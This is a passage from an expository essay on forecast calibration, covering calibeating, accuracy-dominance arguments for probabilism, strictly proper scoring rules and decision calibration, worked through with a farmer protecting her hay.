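After seeing all 100 days, we can easily recalibrate C's forecasts by replacing 0.9 with 0.6 and 0 with 0.1. Foster and Hart's method recalibrates them day by day. Whenever C announces 0.9 or 0, we announce the proportion of wet days among the earlier days on which he gave the same forecast. The method uses only how C groups the days, so it would work equally well if he said "red day" and "blue day".

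The method works because a running average is nearly as good a forecast as the final average. Suppose C has announced 0.9 on *n* days. Foster and Hart use an exact formula for how much our total squared error on those days exceeds what it would have been if we had known the final frequency from the start. We divide each day's squared error by its position among the *n* days and add up the results. No squared error is greater than 1, so the difference is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which is no more than ln *n* + 1. The average difference per day therefore shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

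If a forecaster uses *k* different forecasts over *t* days, our Brier score will exceed the target by at most *k*(ln *t* + 1)/*t*, whatever the weather does. For C, *k* is 2. After 100 days the limit is 0.11, which is too large to be useful. But if he keeps making the same errors, we are certain to have a lower score than his within 600 days, and after 10,000 days we will be within about 0.002 of the target.

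Dawid's dilemma is whether a forecaster with a bad record should correct his forecasts. Dawid admitted that correcting them might not improve them, but Foster and Hart's theorem guarantees that this method will lower the forecaster's Brier score in the long run if he would otherwise have remained miscalibrated. The correction is still incoherent, but the theorem gives him a reason to make it that doesn't depend on any opinion about the weather.

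Calibeating preserves the information in a forecaster's predictions but can't add to it. A forecasts 0.2 every day, so we can only replace his forecast with the frequency of rain so far, and in the long run our score will be no better than his. With several forecasters, we can do better by grouping days by the combination of forecasts they make. Our long-run score will then be at least as good as each of them could achieve with perfect calibration. But five forecasters who each use 11 different forecasts can produce 161,051 combinations, and most of these might never occur twice.

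The corrected forecasts may themselves be miscalibrated, because the running averages keep changing and we may rarely announce the same number twice. Someone else could then calibeat us, and a third person could calibeat her. To prevent this, Foster and Hart group the days by the original forecaster's forecast and apply the random balancing method separately to each group. The resulting forecasts are calibrated to within any chosen margin, and they calibeat him to within a similarly small margin.

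### Scores other than the Brier score

These guarantees are about squared errors, but a farmer cares about her hay. Her loss depends on the weather and the forecast she acts on, so it can also be used to score the forecaster. This score is proper because acting on the true probability minimizes her expected loss. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, ask whether their earlier results hold for all bounded proper scores, which can't give infinite penalties.

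If a forecaster's penalty for miscalibration goes to zero under the Brier score, it also goes to zero under any bounded proper score. This is because the penalty under that score is at most a constant multiple of the square root of the Brier penalty.

However, calibeating under the Brier score doesn't always mean calibeating under other measures of loss. B and D are both calibrated and have Brier scores of 0.12, so if their records continued in the same way, D would calibeat B. But the farmer whose protection costs 0.5 would still lose more by following D than by following B. Foster and Hart give a similar example with two perfectly calibrated forecasters and the spherical score, a standard alternative to the Brier score.

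One solution, from Foster and Hart, is to group the days by both the original forecaster's announcement and our own, then use a randomized method to calibeat this finer grouping. This works for every bounded proper score at the same time.

The simple method of announcing past frequencies works only for scores that change gradually with the forecast. The farmer's loss can jump, because a tiny change in the forecast can cross her decision threshold and make her switch acts. Suppose protection costs her 0.3, the original forecaster gives the same forecast every day, and she acts on the frequency of rain so far. If it rains whenever that frequency is at or below 0.3 and stays dry whenever it is higher, the frequency will settle at 0.3. But she will leave her hay out on every wet day and pay for protection on every dry one. She will lose an average of 0.51 a day, when she could have lost 0.3 by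 always or never protecting the hay.

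## Accuracy arguments and scoring rules

We can score a forecast only once we know the weather. But philosophers have used scores to criticise credences in advance, by showing that a different set of credences would score better whatever the weather turns out to be.

This is the central argument of the accuracy-first programme in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and rational belief. Its defenders hold that credences are better the closer they are to the truth, apart from any use we make of them, and try to derive the requirements of rationality from the aim of being accurate. Joyce gave the argument its modern form in 1998. He wanted to improve on the arguments of van Fraassen and Shimony by judging credences by their closeness to the truth rather than to frequencies, without relying on bets or preferences.

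### A proof for two credences

Suppose again that the farmer has a credence of 0.2 in rain and 0.7 in no rain. If it rains, her errors are 0.8 and 0.7, and their squares add up to 1.13. If it stays dry, her errors are 0.2 and 0.3, and the total is 0.13. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would give a lower total in both cases.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Total if it rains | Total if it stays dry |
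|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.7 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

One set of credences dominates another if it scores better in every possible world, which here means in both kinds of weather.

A diagram shows why coherent credences can always do this. The horizontal axis is the credence in rain, and the vertical axis is the credence in no rain. The perfectly accurate credences are at (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it stays dry. The farmer's total is the squared distance from her own point to the one for the actual weather. Coherent credences add up to 1, so they all lie on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

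The farmer's point, (0.2, 0.7), is off this line. The perpendicular from her point meets the line at (0.25, 0.75) and has a squared length of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. By Pythagoras's theorem, her point's squared distance to (1, 0) is 0.005 greater than that of (0.25, 0.75), and the same is true of the squared distances to (0, 1). Moving to the line therefore lowers her total by 0.005 in either kind of weather. The same argument applies to every other incoherent pair, because each has its own perpendicular to the line.

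The argument also depends on the converse, that nothing dominates a coherent pair. If she moves along the line, she gets further from one of its ends. If she moves off the line, her new point is further from both ends than the foot of the perpendicular from it to the line. That foot is either her starting point or a point further from one end than her starting point, so she still ends up further from at least one end.

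The proof doesn't show that the farmer should adopt 0.25 and 0.75 in particular. In Konek's example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but his credence is 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 dominate his, with a total of 0.5 against 0.68. But he would do better to adopt 0.2 and 0.8. Their total is 1.28 if the coin lands heads and 0.08 if it lands tails, so given the chances, their expected total is 0.32. Joyce compares the dominating credences to the weather in northern Manitoba. Someone can say that it is better in every season than the weather at Vostok in Antarctica without recommending Manitoba.

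### The general theorem

For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every possible world, and no other set scores at least as well as a coherent one in every possible world. De Finetti proved this for the Brier score. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove it for every continuous, strictly proper score, summed over any finite list of events.

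Suppose someone has a credence of 0.95 in heavy rain tomorrow but only 0.55 in rain of any kind. Credences of 0.6 and 0.9, respectively, dominate hers because their summed squared error is lower whether it rains heavily, rains less heavily or doesn't rain at all.

| Weather | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.6 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.17 |
| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.37 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.17 |

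Their proof has the same structure as the diagram. Each possible world is a point, with a coordinate of 1 for every event that happens and 0 for every event that does not. Coherent sets of credences are exactly the weighted averages of these points, so they fill the region between the points.

The distance from a credence *p* to a credence *x* is now the amount by which someone with credence *p* expects *x* to score worse than *p*. For the Brier score, this is (*p* − *x*)². For other strictly proper scores, the distance from *p* to *x* may differ from the distance from *x* to *p*, but it is still zero only when *p* and *x* are equal. This kind of distance, called a Bregman divergence, obeys an inequality that replaces Pythagoras's theorem. Moving from an incoherent set of credences to the nearest coherent one reduces the distance from every possible world by at least the distance between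 the two sets.

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to many scores that are not sums over separate events. The score still has to be proper, and this requirement is the most disputed part of the argument.

### Why the score must be strictly proper

The theorem fails for absolute error, which seems as natural a measure of inaccuracy as squared error. The farmer's credences of 0.2 and 0.7 have a total absolute error of 1.5 if it rains and 0.5 if it stays dry. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 have the same totals, so she has no reason to change.

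With three possibilities, the results are worse. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, describes an urn with a red, a green and a blue ball, from which someone will draw one at random. If we have a credence of 1/3 in each colour, our total absolute error is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever ball comes out. If we have a credence of 0 in each, our total error is 1. By this measure, being certain that the ball will not be red, green or blue is better than having the coherent credences of 1/3.

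Norton (2016), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, considers scores that raise each error to a fixed power and add up the results. He shows that when there are more than two possibilities, only the square supports the theorem. Suppose we cube the errors, and tomorrow's temperature must fall in one of five ranges. Credences of 0.2 in each range give a total of 0.544, but credences of 1/3 in each, which are incoherent because they add up to 5/3, give a lower total of 0.444. Even an exponent of 1.99 or 2.01 slightly favours incoherent credences.

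The accuracy-first programme therefore has to explain why these measures are wrong. In 1998 Joyce required that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be strictly more accurate than either. This excludes absolute error, which counts the farmer's credences, the credences 0.25 and 0.75, and the set halfway between them as equally inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* recounts Patrick Maher's objection to the requirement. Joyce had justified it on the ground that extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue, but Maher pointed out that this shows only that the halfway set should not be less accurate than the other two. Absolute error meets that condition. In 2009, Joyce conceded that his original conditions were "not all well justified".

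Joyce's later defence, which he adapts from Allan Gibbard, concerns what people should think of their own credences. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain expects her credence to have an absolute error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. She expects certainty of rain to have an error of only 0.4. So if absolute error measures inaccuracy, she must think that certainty would probably be closer to the truth than her own credence. Joyce argues that nobody can reasonably rely on a credence while thinking this. Yet a credence of 0.6 is clearly reasonable for someone who knows only that the chance of rain is 0.6, so absolute error must be the wrong measure of inaccuracy.

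If any coherent set of credences could be reasonable in this way, every acceptable measure must be strictly proper. Joyce also proves a theorem from a weaker premise, which he corrected after publication. The premise is that a measure is unacceptable if, for some coherent set of credences, a different set does at least as well in every possible world. If a measure is not ruled out by this premise, is finite and continuous, and always gives a better score when credences move closer to the truth, then every incoherent set is dominated by some coherent set.

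The weaker premise still protects only coherent credences. Joyce's reason is again that any coherent set might match the known chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections. The first, from Hájek, is that people have credences in propositions about the chances themselves, and it isn't obvious that such propositions have chances. The entry suggests that ethical and mathematical claims may not have chances either. The second is that a similar argument seems to protect incoherent credences. Suppose a mischievous God convinces someone that a certain incoherent set is the only rational response to her evidence. If she should then adopt it, no acceptable measure may count another set as better in every world. A defender of Joyce will answer that she shouldn't adopt it, because it is incoherent, but this assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

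### Calibration as a test of accuracy measures

In a 2016 book, Richard Pettigrew tried to derive strict propriety from the value of calibration. His argument uses what he calls the well-calibrated counterpart of a set of credences. To find it, we group the propositions that have the same credence and replace that credence with the proportion of them that are true. In our Brier score comparison, forecaster C announced 0.9 and 0 where the frequencies of rain were 0.6 and 0.1, and B's forecasts are the well-calibrated counterpart of C's.

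Pettigrew's axiom, Decomposition, is that

D(*v*, *c*) = αD(*c*ʷ, *c*) + βD(*v*, *c*ʷ).

Here *c* is the person's set of credences, *c*ʷ is its well-calibrated counterpart, and *v* is the ideal set, with a credence of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. D measures distance, and α and β are positive weights. Inaccuracy is therefore a weighted sum of a person's distance from calibration and the inaccuracy she would have if calibrated. With the Brier score, both weights are 1, and C's score of 0.146 is the sum of C's distance from calibration, 0.026, and B's score, 0.12, as in Murphy's decomposition. Pettigrew proves that every additive, continuous measure that satisfies the axiom is strictly proper.

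Levinstein objected in another 2017 paper that someone who thinks accuracy is the only basic value has to explain why calibration matters, not assume it in an axiom about accuracy. Williams and Pettigrew report two versions of his objection. The first is that Pettigrew defends adding up errors by arguing that we should assess each credence without regard to the others, but whether a credence of 0.7 is calibrated depends on which other propositions have a credence of 0.7. The second is that the axiom seems to treat calibration and closeness to the truth as two separate values.

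Williams and Pettigrew replace Decomposition with a simpler condition, the Calibration Test, based on Ramsey's remark about yellow toadstools. Suppose a person will have the same credence in every proposition on some list. A measure passes the test if, for every such list, the most accurate credence by that measure equals the proportion of the propositions that are true. They prove that an additive, continuous measure passes exactly when it is strictly proper.

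The proof is short. Let *s*(1, *x*) be the inaccuracy of a credence *x* in a truth, and *s*(0, *x*) its inaccuracy in a falsehood. If *k* of *m* toadstools are unwholesome, a credence of *x* that each one is unwholesome has a total inaccuracy of

*k* *s*(1, *x*) + (*m* − *k*) *s*(0, *x*).

Dividing this by *m* and writing *p* for *k*/*m* gives *p* *s*(1, *x*) + (1 − *p*) *s*(0, *x*), which is also the inaccuracy that someone with credence *p* in a single proposition would expect from *x*. So *x* = *p* is always best for the toadstools if and only if it is always best for the single proposition. This covers every fraction *k*/*m*, and continuity extends it to irrational numbers such as 1/√2.

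Suppose seven of ten toadstools are unwholesome, and someone assigns each toadstool the same probability *x* of being unwholesome. The summed squared error is 7(1 − *x*)² + 3*x*², which is lowest at 0.7. The summed absolute error is 7(1 − *x*) + 3*x*, or 7 − 4*x*, which is lowest at 1. Absolute error therefore fails the test, since it gives the best score to someone who is certain that all ten are unwholesome.

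This avoids the first version of Levinstein's complaint, because we compare each credence only with the proportion of truths, which doesn't depend on the person's other credences. It also avoids Joyce's objection that calibrated credences can be less accurate than uncalibrated ones. For rain and no rain, the test ranks credences of 0.5 and 0.5 above 0.6 and 0.6, but it doesn't rank 0.6 and 0.4.

To avoid the second version, Williams and Pettigrew treat calibration as basic and accuracy as a special case of it. They imagine someone who sorts propositions into groups and has one credence for each group. The best credence for a group is the proportion of its propositions that are true. If each proposition has its own group, the best credence is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one.

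The Calibration Test is more plausible than Decomposition because it assumes much less. But a defender of absolute error will ask why 0.7 is the best uniform credence when most of the toadstools are unwholesome. Ramsey's answer relied on his view that a belief of degree 7/10 leads to the act that would be best if the proposition were true in seven cases out of ten. This is a good answer, but it appeals to action, which the accuracy-first programme was supposed to avoid.

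### Whether the premises assume the conclusion

Norton thinks all these arguments are circular. A valid proof can't establish more than its premises contain, so a proof that credences must be probabilities needs premises at least as strong as that claim. He predicts that whenever defenders offer a premise they find natural, a critic will be able to show where it presupposes probabilities, and the defenders will then have to look for another.

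He finds a bias even in the original use of these scores, which was to get people to reveal their opinions. Suppose the farmer's penalty is the sum of the squared errors in her two announcements, and she calculates her expected penalty with credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.7 in no rain. She expects to do best by announcing about 0.22 and 0.78, which are her credences scaled up to add to 1. The score therefore rewards her for lying about her credences in a way that makes them look coherent. The bias did no harm when meteorologists used the score, because they already assumed that forecasts were probabilities.

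Norton also objects to adding up errors. Suppose one person has five errors of 0.1 each, and another has four of 0.01 and one of 0.46. Both totals are 0.5, but it is not obvious that the two people are equally inaccurate.

Norton's general argument would count against every valid proof, since the premises of a valid proof are always at least as strong as its conclusion. We should instead judge a proof by whether someone who doubts its conclusion could still have good reason to accept its premises. By that standard, Joyce's protection of coherent credences is weak, as Norton says. The Calibration Test does better. It assumes that the best uniform credence is a proportion, and proportions obey the laws of probability. But someone can doubt that credences should obey those laws and still agree that 0.7 is the right number for ten toadstools she cannot tell apart.

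Norton's defence of the rejected measures is less convincing. Joyce objects that absolute error favours a credence of 0 in every possibility. Norton replies that in the Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival to probability theory, a belief of 0 can represent complete ignorance instead of certainty that the proposition is false. But if 0 represents ignorance, we have no reason to call it perfectly accurate whenever the proposition is false.

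Aaron Bronfman raised a different problem. Even if every acceptable measure is strictly proper, the measures may disagree about which coherent credences dominate an incoherent set. Konek gives the example of someone with credences of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation, and applies two scores to her. The logarithmic score is −ln *x* for a credence *x* in a truth and −ln(1 − *x*) for a credence *x* in a falsehood. The spherical score is 1 − *x*/√(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²) for a truth and 1 − (1 − *x*)/√(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²) for a falsehood. To dominate her credences, a coherent pair must have a credence in the proposition between about 0.849 and 0.859 under the logarithmic score, but between about 0.839 and 0.848 under the spherical score, so no coherent pair dominates hers under both. If neither score is the correct one, any coherent pair she moves to could turn out less accurate than her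 original pair by one of them.

Joyce compares an incoherent person to someone in Boston who would be better off somewhere in Australia according to each of two theories of well-being. One theory ranks Sydney above Boston and Coober Pedy below it, and the other does the opposite, so it doesn't follow that she should move. Joyce answers that the problem disappears if a single measure of accuracy is correct in each context, even if we don't know which. He adds that an incoherent person at least knows that, by every acceptable measure, some alternative is better than her own probabilities, and a coherent person is never in that position. This seems enough to make incoherence a defect, though not to show the incoherent person how to correct it.

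*Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* questions what it means for one set of credences to be more accurate "in every possible world". George Orwell was Eric Blair, and on a standard view of names there is no possible world in which they were different people. A credence of 0.9 that Orwell was Blair is then less accurate in every world than a credence of 1. But if the relevant worlds are the ones a person can't rule out, someone who hasn't heard of the pen name does nothing wrong by having a credence of 0.9. The paper concludes that neither kind of theorem can justify any principle of rationality, because no choice between such readings is satisfactory. That is too pessimistic about simple cases, since credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.7 in no rain are less accurate in every world than 0.25 and 0.75 on any reading that excludes contradictions.

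### Coherent credences that are badly wrong

Consider the farmer who has a credence of 0.05 in rain and 0.95 in no rain, although it rains on 40 percent of days. Her summed squared error is 1.805 on a wet day and 0.005 on a dry one. Credences of 0.4 and 0.6 would give totals of 0.72 and 0.32, which are much better on wet days but worse on dry ones. These credences therefore don't dominate hers, and no others do either, because hers are coherent.

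Over many days, the farmer's average total is 0.725. Credences of 0.4 and 0.6 would average 0.48, and her neighbour's incoherent credences of 0.39 and 0.60 would average almost the same as that. A longer record doesn't help the dominance argument, because in some possible worlds nearly every day is dry and the farmer's credences are excellent. Konek makes the same point by noting that superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records, and conspiracy theorists may both be perfectly coherent.

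The argument therefore supports only the coherence claim. To criticise the farmer, we have to look at how accurate her credences are in the actual world and explain why she should care about their accuracy when she has hay to protect.

### Scores as averages of decision losses

In 1989, Mark Schervish proved a result that connects scores with decisions. Suppose protecting the hay costs *q*, and the farmer protects it when her credence in rain, *x*, is greater than *q*. We can measure her loss by how much worse she does than if she had known the weather. If she leaves the hay out and it rains, she loses 1 instead of *q*, so the mistake costs her 1 − *q*. If she protects the hay and the weather stays dry, the mistake costs her *q*.

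Suppose also that *q* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and her credence is 0.3. If it rains, she will have made a mistake whenever *q* is above 0.3. Her average loss is the integral of 1 − *q* from 0.3 to 1, which is 0.7²/2, or 0.245. If it stays dry, she will have made a mistake whenever *q* is below 0.3, and her average loss is 0.3²/2, or 0.045. The Brier scores for a forecast of 0.3 are 0.49 and 0.09, twice these losses.

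We get other scores by making some thresholds count for more than others. If *m*(*q*) is the weight on threshold *q*, the scores for a true and a false proposition are

*s*(1, *x*) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − *q*) *m*(*q*) d*q* and *s*(0, *x*) = ∫₀ˣ *q* *m*(*q*) d*q*.

Schervish showed that a continuous score that gives 0 for perfect accuracy is strictly proper if and only if it has this form and every interval of thresholds has some weight. For the Brier score, *m*(*q*) is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic score it is 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is very large near 0 and 1. For the spherical score it is highest at 0.5.

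This explains strict propriety better than reflection on accuracy does. If the farmer's credence in rain is 0.3, she expects acting on 0.3 to be best at every threshold. Acting on 0.4 would change her choices only at thresholds between 0.3 and 0.4, where she would expect to do worse. If those thresholds have any weight, she must expect 0.4 to score worse overall. If she knew that protection would always cost 0.2, she could give all the weight to that threshold. The score would then be proper but not strictly proper, because 0.3 and 0.9 lead to the same act. No weighting of thresholds gives absolute error.

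The result also gives the farmer with a credence of 0.05 a practical reason to care about accuracy. If it rains on 40 percent of days and all thresholds are equally likely, she loses an average of about 0.18 per decision through her mistakes. With a credence of 0.4, she would lose 0.12.

Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to argue that the value of accuracy comes from the decisions people expect to face, so the right score can differ between people and between propositions. Someone deciding whether to insure against a rare flood may need to distinguish a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001. If the flood comes, the logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, while the Brier scores are 0.98 and almost 1. Levinstein assumes that people are coherent and maximise expected utility, so he explains why such people should value accuracy but doesn't argue that they should be coherent.

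Konek explains that in 2020 Pettigrew combined Schervish's theorem with the dominance theorem to give a practical argument for probabilism. Suppose the farmer will use her credence of 0.2 in rain for one decision and her credence of 0.7 in no rain for another, with all thresholds equally likely. If it rains, she will lose an average total of 0.565 over the two decisions, but with credences of 0.25 and 0.75 she would lose 0.5625. If it stays dry, the corresponding losses are 0.065 and 0.0625. The coherent credences therefore lose her less on average whether or not it rains. Unlike a Dutch book argument, this one doesn't require a cunning opponent.

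However, it assumes that she maximises expected utility, and like the betting argument, it presupposes part of probabilism. When she uses her credence of 0.2 in rain, the calculation gives a weight of 0.8 to no rain, although her credence in no rain is 0.7.

The advantage is also an average over thresholds, so dominating credences can lead to a worse choice in a particular decision. Konek gives Joshua a choice between two options. The first is worth 3 if his coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and the second is worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. The second has the higher expected utility if his credence in heads is below 1/3. His credence is 0.2, so he chooses the second option, which has an expected utility of 4.6 because the chance of heads is also 0.2. If he raised his credence in heads to 0.5, as in the coherent pair that dominates his own, he would choose the first option, which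 has an expected utility of only 3.8.

Konek considers weighting each threshold by the objective chance of facing the corresponding kind of decision, by the person's own credence that she will face it, or by how much she cares about getting it right. The first two weightings give her a good reason to prefer credences with a better expected score, but the third may not. If she cares most about floods but will only ever have to decide about hay, Konek says that preferring credences because they would guide her well in a flood is no better than wishful thinking.

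## What calibration guarantees to someone who acts on a forecast

A score can average over many decisions, but a farmer with hay in the field has one decision to make, usually at a cost she knows. If she relies on someone else's forecasts and the forecaster is calibrated, she doesn't need to adjust them before acting. Among all policies that use only the forecast, treating it as the true probability of rain gives her the lowest average loss, and that average equals the one she would calculate from the forecasts themselves.

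### The theorem and its converse

Take all the days on which the forecaster announces a particular probability *p*. Because he is calibrated, it rains on a proportion *p* of them. A policy that uses only the forecast can't tell these days apart, so suppose the farmer chooses the same act on all of them. If the act's losses are *L*(wet) and *L*(dry) in the two kinds of weather, her average loss on those days is

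*p* × *L*(wet) + (1 − *p*) × *L*(dry).

This average loss equals the expected loss she calculates if she takes *p* to be the probability of rain, so the act with the lowest expected loss also has the lowest average loss. Choosing between acts at random can't improve on it, because the result would be an average of the acts' losses. The same reasoning applies to every other probability he announces, and adding up the losses across the groups proves the theorem.

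Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives the same proof for forecasts with more than two outcomes, such as dry weather, showers and storms. The forecaster must then be calibrated for the whole set of probabilities he announces. Across the days when he gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they must occur with those frequencies.

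Someone who acts on calibrated forecasts can't do worse than she would by protecting her hay every day or by never protecting it, because both policies are among those the theorem compares. The coherence arguments offer no such guarantee. The farmer who had a credence of 0.05 in rain satisfied all of Savage's postulates, but lost twice as much as she would have by protecting her hay every day. For someone who acts on calibrated forecasts, the theorem supports both the maximisation claim and the success claim, provided that she wants the lowest average loss and the forecasts really are calibrated over the days in question.

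Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, also prove the converse, that a forecaster must be perfectly calibrated if trusting him is the best policy for every decision problem. Suppose it rains with frequency *r* on the days he announces *p*, where *r* differs from *p*. A farmer whose protection cost is between *r* and *p* will choose the wrong act on all those days, and she could do better by changing her act on them and continuing to trust his other forecasts.

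The cost used in this proof depends on the error. Gopalan and Hu instead use one decision problem that can detect any error. A person names a number *a* between 0 and 1 and receives 1 − (*a* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. If she trusts the forecaster, she names his forecast, and she loses the average squared gap between his forecasts and the corresponding frequencies of rain. This loss is the miscalibration term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, and it is zero only if he is calibrated.

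### What three forecasters cost a farmer

We can compare forecasters A, B and C by what a farmer loses if she trusts them over the same 100 days. A always announces the base rate of 0.2. B announces 0.6 and 0.1, which match the frequencies of rain, and C exaggerates these to 0.9 and 0. The last column is the loss she would expect if she took C's forecasts at face value.

| Cost of protection | Loss with A | Loss with B | Loss with C | Loss expected from C's forecasts |
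|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 14 |

If protection costs 0.3 a day, the farmer who trusts B spends 6 to protect the hay on 20 days. She expects to lose 8 more on the other 80 days, and she does. If she trusts A instead, she never protects the hay, and she loses 20, as she expected. She can't do better by using A's forecasts differently, since protecting the hay every day would cost 30. A, the base-rate forecaster, therefore meets the guarantee in full. Calibration ensures that she makes the best use of his forecasts by trusting them, but they are of little use to her because they are the same every day.

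C's follower always loses 8 more than she expects, because it rains on eight of the days when he is certain it will stay dry. But at a cost of 0.3, she still protects the hay on the same days as B's follower, and no other use of C's forecasts would have cost her less. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) separates the two parts of the theorem, calling them "no surprises" and "no regrets". At this cost, C satisfies only the second.

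In general, miscalibration harms a farmer only if it moves a forecast across her decision threshold. C changes 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0, so he misleads only people whose protection costs are between 0.6 and 0.9 or below 0.1. If protection costs 0.05, a farmer who follows C leaves the hay out on 80 days when she should protect it, and loses 4 more than if she had followed B. If it costs 0.7, she protects the hay on 20 days when it isn't worth the price, and loses 2 more than with B. Full calibration is therefore sufficient but not necessary for any one decision.

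The guarantee also doesn't rank forecasters. C's follower does better than A's at every cost between 0.1 and 0.6, although only A is calibrated. Gopalan and Hu give a more extreme example, in which it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always announces 0.5, and another announces 0.51 on every wet day and 0.49 on every dry day. The second is very badly calibrated, since it always rains when he announces 0.51 and never when he announces 0.49. Yet nobody would do worse by trusting him than by trusting the first, and a farmer whose protection costs 0.5 would protect her hay on every wet day and no others.

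### The calibrated counterpart

B is C's calibrated counterpart because he replaces each of C's numbers with the frequency of rain on the days when C gave that number. Schervish compares miscalibrated forecasters with such counterparts. Whatever protection costs, someone who trusts the counterpart loses no more than someone who trusts the original forecaster, because acting on the true frequency is best for each group of days. Gopalan and Hu prove that the best policy using C's forecasts does exactly as well as trusting B.

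Seidenfeld pointed out that we need the record to construct the counterpart, which weakens the apparent reason for every forecaster to be calibrated. On the first morning, nobody knows that C's 0.9 should be 0.6, so C can't adopt the counterpart's forecasts when he needs them. Foster and Hart's calibeating corrects forecasts day by day, but it needs a long record.

### Standards that depend on the decision

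Full calibration becomes very demanding when there are many outcomes. A forecaster who divides his probability among ten temperature ranges in steps of 0.1 can announce 92,378 different forecasts, and we would need many days with each one to check them all. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, note that the data needed to calibrate an existing forecaster without making him less accurate grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. A farmer with two possible acts doesn't need full calibration, so researchers have looked for standards that protect users and are easier to meet.

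Zhao and colleagues introduced decision calibration in 2021. Kiyani and colleagues use a slightly stronger version, which groups the days by the act the forecast recommends. In each group, the average forecast must equal the frequency of rain. The farmer needs only two checks, one for the days she protects the hay and one for the days she leaves it out.

For example, suppose forecaster E agrees with B on the 80 drier days, but announces 0.5 on ten of the wetter days and 0.7 on the other ten. It rains on six days in each ten, so E isn't calibrated. He still passes both checks if protecting the hay costs 0.3 a day. The farmer then protects it on all 20 wetter days, when his average forecast is 0.6, and her total loss is 14, as she expects. If protection costs 0.65 a day, he fails. She then pays 6.5 to protect the hay on the ten days he announces 0.7, when leaving it out would have cost her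 less.

Decision calibration means that the farmer can't do better by switching from one act to another on all the days she took it. If the average forecast on the days she protects the hay is above her threshold, so is the frequency of rain on those days, and she did better by protecting it than she would have by leaving it out on all of them. C fails the checks at a cost of 0.3, yet the farmer loses nothing by trusting him, so even this weaker standard is sufficient but not necessary.

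Kleinberg and colleagues introduced U-calibration in 2023 for forecasters who don't know who will use their forecasts. A forecaster's U-calibration error is the largest extra loss that any user with bounded losses could have from trusting him instead of repeating the best single act every day. C's error isn't zero, because when protecting the hay costs 0.05 a day, his follower loses 9, while protecting it every day would cost 5.

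A forecaster can meet this standard without being calibrated. Suppose someone announces 0.5 and 0.1 where the frequencies are 0.6 and 0.1. At a cost of 0.55, his follower never protects the hay and loses 20. She could have lost 19 by reading his 0.5 as 0.6, but neither always protecting the hay nor never protecting it would have been better than trusting him, and the same is true at every other cost. The standard protects people only from forecasts that are worse than none, and they may still be making poor use of the forecasts they have.

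Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose on average by trusting the forecasts instead of making the best possible use of them. It is zero only for a calibrated forecaster. Gopalan and Hu show that this loss is between *e*² and 2*e*, where *e* is the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between forecasts and frequencies.

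For C, *e* is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14, so nobody can lose more than 0.28 a day by trusting him, whatever the decision. For decisions about hay, the loss is always below 0.08.

Two examples show why the range between *e*² and 2*e* is so wide. Suppose a forecaster always announces 0.5, but it rains on 55 percent of days. Someone who wins 1 for each correct guess about the weather, and who guesses "dry" when the forecast is even, will be right on 45 percent of days. Guessing "rain" would have made her right on 55 percent, so she loses 0.1 a day on average, or 2*e*. Suppose another forecaster's announcements are spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, and each is 0.05 too high. He has the same *e*, but his calibration decision loss is at most about 0.0026, because for any threshold, only the few forecasts just above it lead to the wrong act, and there the two acts are almost equally good.

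Because errors far from a threshold do no harm, a forecaster can reduce calibration decision loss faster than he can reduce the gaps themselves. Hu and Wu give a randomized method that makes this loss shrink at least as fast as (log *T*)/√*T* over *T* days, whatever the weather. Gopalan and Hu report that no method can guarantee that the expected calibration error shrinks faster than about 1/*T*^0.456.

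### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

Decision calibration allows errors to cancel within a group. Suppose protection costs 0.3, and the farmer hears 0.4 on ten days and 0.8 on another ten. It rains on two of the first ten and all of the second ten. She protects the hay on all 20 days and loses 6. The average forecast is 0.6 and it rained on 12 of the 20 days, so the forecaster passes the check. But if she had left the hay out on the 0.4 days, she would have lost 2 on those days and 3 on the others, a total of 5.

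She couldn't have known this in advance if she had been promised only decision calibration. Kiyani and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst case across all the frequencies of rain that this promise allows. They prove that under decision calibration the farmer should still trust the forecasts.

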